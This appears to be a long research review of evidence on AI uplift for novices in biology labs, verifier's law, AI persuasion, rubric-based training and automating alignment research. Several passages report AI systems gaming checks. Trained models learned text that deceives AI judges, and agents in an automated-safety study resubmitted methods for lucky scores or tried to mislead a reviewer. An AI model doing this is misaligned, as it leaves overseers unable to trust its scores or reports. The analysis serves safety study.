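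These results complicate the argument that attackers need to check answers. If a model is right more often than a novice, the novice can do better by accepting its answers unchecked. A novice who cannot judge the answers is then limited by how often they are wrong. At 49% accuracy, that is still a serious limit for a project that needs many correct answers, but it weakens as models improve.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because attackers who are refused know to look elsewhere. Developers would then be deliberately using attackers' inability to check answers as a defence. But this would not stop attackers who can recognise a false answer, and it would mislead honest users whose questions a filter wrongly classed as dangerous. It would also require developers to build systems that sometimes deceive people.

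### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

None of these studies separates the inability to check an answer from the lack of practical skill to use it. They compared people with and without AI but did not vary how well participants could check the advice. A novice in a laboratory may fail because they followed a wrong instruction or because they carried out a correct one badly. Scholars of tacit knowledge disagree about how much it matters, and a low success rate cannot settle the dispute.

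Differences between tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial are some evidence that wrong advice mattered. Growing cells requires careful handling, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half the novices managed it even without AI. The AI group got usable step-by-step instructions and probably did somewhat better. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but both groups requested the correct ones at similar rates, and AI did not raise the success rate.

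Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise wrong answers or ask useful follow-up questions. They also suggest, as another explanation, that participants did not know how to use the models effectively. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of an experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that participants needed to see how to do the work.

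The DNA task also shows that people may see an experiment fail without learning why. Participants could send samples for sequencing and get the results within 24 hours, so they could find out that they had assembled the wrong DNA. But they could not tell from the results whether the AI's recommendation or their own work was at fault. An attacker in the same position might repeat the experiment several times with the same wrong materials.

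Novices can recognize some wrong advice but not all of it. In early tests at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, a mistake they could see at once. But a recommendation for the wrong piece of DNA looks as plausible as the right one to someone who does not know what either piece does.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examines the advice AI models gave participants in the larger trial. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The analysis is good evidence that bad advice was common, but it does not show how many people would have succeeded with good advice, since some might still have failed at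 the practical work.

### Newer models

Neither laboratory study used a model from 2026, and no comparable trial with such models seems to have appeared. Hong and colleagues tested systems that are now more than a year old. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, calls their results a "snapshot" to compare with future ones.

The tests that cover newer models mostly measure what the models can do alone. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, while a 2026 model recommended the correct ones. If this improvement is typical, an attacker who cannot check advice will receive wrong advice less often.

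Models are still unreliable at deciding what to do next in a laboratory project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of real projects and asked them to choose the next step. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, but the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. Sometimes an agent had the relevant knowledge but used it only after a one-sentence hint. This suggests that an expert could get more help than a novice from the same model, because the expert would know what hint to give. However, the benchmark comes from a company, Gamow Labs, and has only 20 tasks, which each agent attempted once.

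AI systems could also help novices check their own work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that test whether agents can interpret raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations that a beginner might struggle with. A model that did this reliably would help attackers learn more from failed experiments, so they would need fewer attempts.

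### Which attackers the argument still covers

The argument is strongest for a novice or small group that lacks relevant expertise, works with living organisms and uses a model that often makes mistakes. They can make only a few attempts because each one is slow, costly and possibly dangerous, and they may not be able to tell why an attempt failed. Hong and colleagues' results fit this version of the argument, but they do not prove that the inability to check was the cause.

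This protection is much weaker against attackers who can easily test answers and see the result, as in phishing and many attempts to exploit software flaws. It also does little to hold back experts, who can discard most wrong answers before acting on them. An expert already knows much of what a novice would learn from an AI system, but can make better use of any new information it provides.

Novices may also get someone else to do the practical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the trials by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, and notes that neither covers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Outsourcing the work in this way would remove much of the need for manual skill. Trained staff might also correct the AI's mistakes without knowing what the experiment was for. But they might recognise its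 purpose and report it, which is one reason screening at such laboratories could matter.

As models become more accurate, the argument will also weaken for novices who do their own laboratory work, although these novices will still need practical skill.

### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could separate the two obstacles by giving participants the same AI system and a harmless laboratory task. An expert would mark every error in the AI's advice for half the participants, while the other half would receive the advice unmarked. Within each group, half would do the laboratory work themselves, and the rest would direct a technician who followed their instructions exactly, without correcting mistakes.

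| | Participant does the laboratory work | Technician does the laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| No expert checks the AI's advice | Participant lacks both checking ability and manual skill | Participant lacks only checking ability |
| Expert marks errors in the AI's advice | Participant lacks only manual skill | Participant lacks neither |

If marking errors greatly increased the success rate, the inability to check would be an important barrier. If marking errors made little difference but the technicians increased the success rate, manual skill would matter more. The researchers could also limit some participants to two attempts to test whether checking matters most when attempts are scarce. A group without AI would show how much the AI helped overall.

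The trial would need many people if success were as rare as in Hong and colleagues' study. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15% with 80% probability takes about 140 people in each of the two groups. An easier task would help, and so would dividing the experiment into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. They also propose adding problems that are hard to diagnose, such as mislabelled samples, which would more directly test how well people check for errors.

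Time is probably a bigger difficulty than money. Setting up the eight-week trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, most of it fixed, so adding another model would be fairly easy. METR recommends a regular series of such trials, perhaps two a year, and wants researchers to begin designing studies with expert teams. Expert studies would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define, but they would cover attackers the current trials leave out.

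Even a large effect would not raise risk proportionally. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold improvement with AI.

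## Which abilities grow fastest when training depends on checking?

People have less need to check an AI system's answers as it becomes more accurate, so the risks depend partly on which abilities improve first. In July 2025, Jason Wei proposed what he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. If he is right, the difficulty of checking some tasks gives people some extra protection, because developers also struggle to train AI systems to do them. But abilities that are easy to check should improve quickly, including some dangerous ones.

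### How a check becomes a training signal

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. A checker can judge a solution within seconds.
3. It can judge many solutions at the same time.
4. Its verdicts closely match how good the solutions really are.
5. It can rank solutions by how good they are, as well as accept or reject them.

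One widely used form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem. For each attempt, the training program calculates

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

where *r* is the score of one attempt, and *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of all the scores in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and attempts with a negative *A* less likely. If two of eight attempts pass a test and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an *A* of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

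If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. The fifth condition matters because, with partial credit, the model could still learn from the best of the eight failures. Noise also weakens the signal. If a checker passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a right answer scores only 0.3 points more than a wrong one on average. Speed matters too, because a checker that takes one second can score 86,400 attempts a day, while a trial of Wei's bison and broccoli diet would take years to score one.

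As evidence, Wei points out that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. But he says a benchmark that didn't meet them would be unlikely to become popular. Researchers therefore have few records of how AI systems perform on hard-to-check work, which may partly explain why they see little progress there.

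### Dangerous abilities that are easy to score

Wei's conditions give a rough idea of which dangerous abilities developers could train most easily.

| Condition | Breaking into a test computer | Changing someone's opinion in a short conversation | Planning a ten-year political campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement about success | High | High, if success means a change in stated opinion | Low |
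| Time needed to check | Seconds | Minutes | Years |
| Many checks at once | Easy, on copies of the computer | Possible, but each needs a participant | Almost impossible |
| Noise | Low | High for one person, lower for an average over many | Very high, because of luck and other people's choices |
| Degrees of success | Some, such as how far the intruder got | Many | Hard to rank |

If long-range strategy lags behind other abilities, this gives some protection against an AI system that pursues its own aims, since a lasting takeover would probably require planning against people who respond to its moves. It gives much less protection against criminals, who can supply the strategy themselves and use the AI system only for the intrusion.

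Developers can make strategy easier to score by turning it into a game. They have trained AI systems to play StarCraft, a long war game in which the game software determines the winner. However, skill at a game with fixed rules may not carry over to politics, where people change the rules and disagree about who is winning.

### Mathematics and computer intrusion

Progress in mathematics fits Wei's rule well. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

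The two figures are not directly comparable, because Epoch's corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would mean the best system solved only about 9% of the others.

AI models' ability to break into computers also seems to be improving quickly. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), recent models outperformed the trend since 2024 on the institute's tasks.

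Both cases support Wei's prediction that checkable abilities will advance quickly, but they do not show that checkability is the cause. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve models' programming, which also helps with intrusion. Models can also learn from a huge amount of published code. A better test would compare these abilities with a hard-to-check one that started at a similar level and received similar investment.

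### Persuasion without truth

When an AI tries to persuade someone, the listener's response is easy to measure, but the truth of the argument may be hard to check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political positions they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

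The debaters shifted people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

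The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

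Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These were general-purpose models instructed to persuade, so the experiments do not show that training on listeners' responses produced the skill. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested a method closer to such training in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model selected one.

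This made open-source chatbots 2.32 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. One small model became at least as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points on average. Telling a chatbot to invent facts did not significantly increase persuasion, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of making more claims. Still, the reward model's score was based only on changed opinions, so it did not penalize falsehoods.

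Training on listeners' responses could therefore make a model more persuasive even on questions where nobody can check its argument, and the people it persuades could include its overseers. However, the participants were members of the public discussing politics, and trained reviewers with time to investigate might be harder to mislead.

### Progress that pass-or-fail tests miss

Hard-to-check abilities may also be improving faster than they seem. In August 2026, a LessWrong researcher asked 12 models to reproduce the original debate experiment with handwritten digits. A correct program had to train the judge and run the game between the two debaters. The researcher listed 14 requirements and gave each model three attempts.

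GPT-3 soon lost track of the task. GPT-4 Turbo often left the hardest parts as placeholders. o1 built a real version of the debate game in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors. In one case, a missing minus sign made the debaters cooperate instead of compete. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

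Judged only by whether they succeeded, almost every attempt before GPT-5 was a failure. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. A simple calculation shows how steady progress can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
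|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 98% | 75% |

A person who tries each new model and rejects its research ideas may likewise conclude that nothing has changed, although the ideas are getting closer to being useful. This is a reason not to assume that today's lag in long-range strategy is permanent. But the experiment covers only one task, mostly programming, and the researcher could write down what a correct answer required, which nobody can yet do for much hard-to-check work.

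### Transfer from checkable to uncheckable tasks

Wei's rule would limit AI systems much less if training on checkable tasks also improved their work on uncheckable ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks it does. In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says there is already "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't".

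Amodei compares this with early language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow set of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, whereas GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path as developers move from mathematics competitions to programming and then many other tasks. He has some doubt about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, mostly agrees with him but expects the skills to work less well on tasks unlike those in training.

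Bowkis and colleagues object that the usual examples of transfer involve tasks that are not hard to supervise. AI systems write well, for instance, but people can judge writing reliably, so developers can train models directly on human feedback about it. Skill at writing is therefore little evidence that abilities transfer to hard-to-supervise tasks.

They also explain why developers would struggle to confirm that training transfers to such tasks. Suppose developers want an AI system to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns what makes models honest. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the system may only learn to predict a flawed measure. To find out whether the training worked, developers would have to judge the new experiments, which they could not do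 to begin with. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could solve this with either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result or a better way to judge the work.

Experiments have found that training a model on some checkable tasks can improve its performance on others. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks, and its scores on six other benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the model had mainly learned a way of finishing work rather than new knowledge about programming. This might also help on uncheckable tasks, but the experiment didn't test that, since a computer could score the answers on all six benchmarks.

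*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives a more direct comparison of copies of one model trained in different ways, including on mathematics with known answers and on ordinary chat scored by a reward model. The chat-trained copy scored 79.2% on a mathematics test, and the copy trained on mathematics scored 79.8%. But copies with nearly the same accuracy on checkable tests scored anywhere from 29.9 to 61.2 on a benchmark of open-ended answers. Almost every method improved the checkable skills, while the quality of open-ended answers depended heavily on the method. This is evidence against assuming that gains on checkable tasks will fully carry over to open-ended ones by themselves.

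### Rubrics and AI judges

Developers do not have to rely on transfer if they can turn an uncheckable task into one they can score. One way is to write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used AI models to write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. In one version of their method, the score was

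*r* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ is the importance of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives a weight of 1.0 to recommending urgent care, 0.9 to avoiding unsafe advice, 0.7 to asking how long the pain has lasted and 0.3 to explaining possible causes. An answer that does everything except ask about the duration scores 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76.

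The most successful version gave the rubric to an AI judge and asked for one overall mark. Training on these marks improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on marks from a judge that had no rubric. These are relative improvements, not percentage-point gains.

Good rubrics still depended on someone knowing a good answer. In a separate HealthBench comparison, models trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the rubric-writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0% if it had not. A model trained with a judge that simply compared its answers with the reference scored 31.7%. Nobody could supply a reference answer for a question that no expert can answer.

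Rubrics can also improve training on checkable tasks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer alone would miss.

A model can satisfy a rubric while its answers get worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical questions using a strong AI judge that applied a rubric. A panel of AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same kinds of judges preferred the original on 78.4%. The researchers attribute the difference to problems the rubric did not cover, so a more careful judge would not have prevented it.

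In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small AI judges to imitate a stronger one, then trained other models on the small judges' scores. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, they rated the models more and more highly, but the stronger judge's ratings eventually fell. When the small judges reasoned first, the stronger judge also rated the models highly. However, when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to write text that deceived AI judges. The same tactic worked on a popular benchmark with a different judge.

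These methods extend training beyond tasks with an answer key. They work best where experts can write good criteria and recognise poor answers. On hard-to-supervise tasks, training most directly rewards convincing the judge, and the ability to do that may grow faster than the ability developers want.

### One verifier, two uses

Better verification helps overseers catch mistakes, but it can also make dangerous abilities grow faster. Wei equates being able to verify solutions with being able to build a training environment. For example, a program that checks whether a reported security flaw is real saves defenders from chasing false alarms. A developer can also use that program to score a model's attempts, which trains the model to find flaws that attackers can exploit.

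Scalable oversight has the same two uses. Bowkis and colleagues explain that developers could train an AI agent directly on the verdicts of an oversight method, or train it on an easier task and use the method only to test whether the skill carried over. The second approach may be more efficient.

Keeping a check out of training also helps it stay informative, because a model trained on a check may learn to exploit the check's mistakes. But even a separate check can become less informative with repeated use. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing, and developers retrain and retest it after each failure. If every version is still flawed and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the first ten versions passes is about 65%. Overseers would need to count the failed attempts as evidence or keep further checks in reserve.

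The benefits and dangers of better checking depend on the task. A better proof checker mainly helps people rely on correct mathematics. A quick and accurate way to score ten-year political strategies would remove one of the main reasons to expect AI's skill at long-term political planning to lag. AI research is a special case because a better measure of progress there could speed up many other abilities at once.

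### A climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* and argue that safety measures in general may increase the danger. They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a minor injury into a probable death.

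Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure will certainly happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

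It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. For example, suppose AI gains one unit of power each year, and the first failure kills 10,000 people for every unit. With a 50% chance of failure each year, the first failure comes after two years on average and kills an expected 20,000 people. If safety measures reduce the annual chance to 10%, the first failure comes after ten years on average and kills an expected 100,000.

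The result changes if safety keeps improving. If the annual chance of failure starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19%, and the expected toll of the first failure is about 3,600. The first premise is then false, and safety measures save many lives.

Cappelen and colleagues call this reply optimism, and doubt that safety can improve fast enough. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, which limits their reliability. Near-perfect safety requires very precise control, while a powerful system can do great damage almost at random. They also consider using AI to improve safety, but argue that even if its ability to protect people kept pace on average with its ability to harm them, a temporary imbalance could be disastrous.

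A second reply is mitigation, which means limiting the damage from a failure, like a net below the climber. The philosophers answer that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and that some damage, such as deaths, is irreversible. They accept that some measures both prevent failures and make them less severe. For example, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber avoid a fall and slow her if she fell.

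The remaining replies concern what happens after the first failure. One is that people might learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one, and another is that AI might do enough good to outweigh the harm. The philosophers respond that learning may be too slow and that the long-term benefits are highly uncertain. A third reply is that if a catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does, preventing smaller disasters beforehand still saves lives. The philosophers answer that such certainty is unjustified, and that AI that seems safe may attract more funding and bring the catastrophe forward, but they accept that this case needs careful weighing.

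The first premise is the weakest part of the argument. A limit on the reliability of safety measures makes failure certain only if people keep taking the risk indefinitely, and they could decide to stop. The argument also barely covers what happens after the first failure, when AI development might continue with or without the safety measures.

Unlike chalk, a check can give people a reason to stop. If it reveals a serious flaw while the system is still weak, developers who are willing to act on the result can fix the flaw or decide not to build a more powerful version. But a check that catches minor errors and misses the serious ones may work like chalk, because it leads developers to trust AI systems with more power.

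## Can safety research be checked as well as capability research?

Developers can fix a serious flaw only if someone finds it in time, and safety research looks for such flaws. Companies now use AI systems for both safety research and capability research, which aims to make AI more powerful. If capability results are easier to check, AI systems may speed up capability research more than safety research.

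Griffin makes this argument in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. He says very little of it is new and that he wanted to collect the points in one place. His argument resembles verifier's law, but it depends on how safe a check is as well as how easy it is.

### A test that nobody can safely run

Researchers often learn by trying something, observing the outcome and adjusting. As with a new drug, though, the most direct test may also be the most dangerous. Griffin illustrates the trade-off with three ways to train an AI system to make money:

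1. It tries to increase the value of a virtual trading account. Mistakes cost nothing, but profits in a simulation may not carry over to a real market.
2. It trades with real money. The feedback is more direct, and the company can limit how much it puts at risk.
3. It tries to increase the value of a whole company by any legal means. This is closest to what the owners want, but mistakes could be very expensive or lead to lawsuits.

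The danger rises gradually along this list. Even in the third case, a reckless company could probably survive several failures and learn from them. Griffin claims only that observing the results would not itself cause a disaster. He accepts that such training could still be unsafe, since the resulting system might be misaligned.

Alignment may have no such sequence. The most direct test would be to deploy an AI system far more capable than people and see whether it causes a catastrophe. If it did, its developers could not correct it and try again. Developers could instead reward research that looks good to human evaluators, but Griffin doubts that this is wise.

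When experts disagree about whether a new training method will make a model more capable, developers can try it and see whether the resulting model scores higher on benchmarks. A safety idea can also raise a benchmark score, but people still have to judge whether that score predicts how a much more powerful system would behave.

### Falling behind on a solvable problem

Griffin concludes that automated alignment research could fail even if alignment is solvable, because success depends on whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before AI systems reach that level.

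Developers could run out of time for safety work. In a hypothetical case, suppose they take 12 months to build the first generation of a new kind of AI system, and each generation makes capability research 50% faster. Each generation also needs six months of safety work, which can start only when the previous generation is finished.

| Generation | Months to build it | Months of safety work it needs | Time left when it is ready |
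|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 months to spare |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 months to spare |
| 3 | 5.3 | 6 | 0.7 months short |
| 4 | 3.6 | 6 | 2.4 months short |

The safety problem can be solved for every generation in this example, but from the third onwards the developers have a new system before they know how to make it safe. If each generation also made safety research 20% faster, this would first happen in the fifth generation. In either case, developers could avoid it by waiting for the safety work to finish.

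### Three grades of research

How far safety research falls behind depends on how much of it resembles capability research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* divides research into three grades that help compare the two.

He calls the easiest kind "number go up". His main example is training a model to predict internet text, which developers measure with cross-entropy loss. This is the natural logarithm of the surprise score that Gorbett and Jana used, so it falls as the model gets better at giving high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a loss of about 1.39, and one that gives every correct token 50% has a loss of about 0.69. A computer can calculate the loss without relying on anyone's opinion. Safety researchers have similar numbers, such as how often a model cheats on a task or flatters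 its user.

Ordinary experimental science is harder to evaluate, because people must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But they can test their interpretations with further experiments and sometimes with mathematics. One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training language models on insecure code made them notably misaligned. Anyone who suspects another explanation can train more models to test it.

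Carlsmith calls research conceptual when people can check it only by thinking and arguing about it. His standard examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting. In AI safety, he includes overall strategies, theories of how intelligent agents work, and the first proposals for debate between AI systems, which researchers have since become better able to test. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside this category because physicists could test its predictions.

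| How people evaluate the work | Example from capability research | Example from safety research |
|---|---|---|
| They calculate a score | Predicting text more accurately | Making a model flatter users less often |
| They run experiments and interpret the results | Finding out why a training method works | Finding out whether insecure code makes models misaligned |
| They think and argue | Planning how to build a far more capable AI system | Arguing that such a system would be safe |

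Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental safety research, because scientists have a good record of evaluating experiments. Safety researchers also have some advantages over biologists, since they can examine every part of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. He is more worried about conceptual research, where disagreements can last for generations.

He hopes that the easier research will help with the harder kind. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, and people could then use the best ones to check conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. But he accepts that any safety case is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine the evidence into an estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect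 undetected errors in that step.

### Judgement in capability research

Capability researchers also need judgement to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. An AI assistant that cheats on programming tasks or agrees with a mistaken plan slows them down. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, because companies have strong commercial reasons to solve such problems and safety researchers could use the solutions.

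However, he points out that mistakes can do more harm in safety research. If a flawed idea ruins a training run, the company loses time and money but can try again. If a flawed safety case leads a company to deploy a dangerous system, the company may not get another chance. A rate of undetected errors that is tolerable in capability research could therefore be disastrous in safety research. Companies might also learn to evaluate fields such as biology only after they have built much more dangerous systems, which would be too late to help.

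### Small steps between models

One reader of Griffin's note replied that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, and that the gaps between models are shrinking as companies release them more often. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, most of the evidence about the old model should apply to the new one. Griffin lists this as one of the disagreements his argument depends on.

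Smaller steps don't automatically reduce the total risk, because there are more of them. Suppose ten large steps each have a 2% chance of making the old evidence misleading. The chance that this happens at least once is about 18%. If developers take a hundred steps instead, each with a 0.2% chance, the total is still about 18%.

Small steps help mainly if problems show up while they are still minor, so that developers can correct them before the next step. This seems likely for faults such as flattery, which users can notice in weak models. It seems less likely for attempts to escape human control. A model that could not escape may have had no reason to try, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how the first model able to escape would behave.

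### Automated work on ten known failures

Much safety work can also be measured already. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents can do such work. They chose ten faults with public benchmarks, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Groups of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them and shared their results.

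For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method closed:

*f* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

where *b* is the original score, *s* is the new score and 1 is perfect. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap. Each fault had between three and five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which means multiplying the *n* values of *f* together and taking the *n*th root. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 40%. One that closes 80%, 40% and none of it has the same ordinary average but scores zero, so agents could not succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

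The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually reduced the fault in longer conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over in this way.

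A problem can count as "mitigated" even when most of it remains. In two runs on flattery, the agents closed about 23% and 29% of the measured gap.

The comparison with human researchers is less informative than it sounds, because the humans could not test their ideas and improve them, while the agents chose their best result from about 150 scored attempts. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

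Choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that agents can cheaply search through many ideas once people have built good benchmarks. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

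In a second experiment, the researchers gave agents human ideas as a starting point. This did not improve the results, so agents may not need much human guidance on problems of this kind.

The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitoring system and a follow-up review identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it used training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. The researchers reported no methods from the detected attempts, but they warn that an agent more determined to get a high score could do more damage.

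An early test of a weaker model working on a stronger one is closer to what developers would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the same score the researchers reported.

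These results are strong evidence against the idea that safety research offers no useful feedback. They don't refute Griffin, because the researchers chose problems they could measure. Chen and colleagues share part of his concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about 30 minutes, but some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days. The researchers expect progress on such failures to continue but think it may be slower than progress in capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

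### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that no benchmark can score. Each agent, again running Claude Opus 4.8, was given the central question from one of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

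The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the lack of original contributions and the nearly unreadable writing. In the second paper, the agent tried a few ways to detect unusual data, failed, and concluded that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal, a conclusion the reviewer called "a huge leap".

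The agents began with ideas that resembled the authors' own, and did all the engineering without help. But they abandoned promising ideas after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

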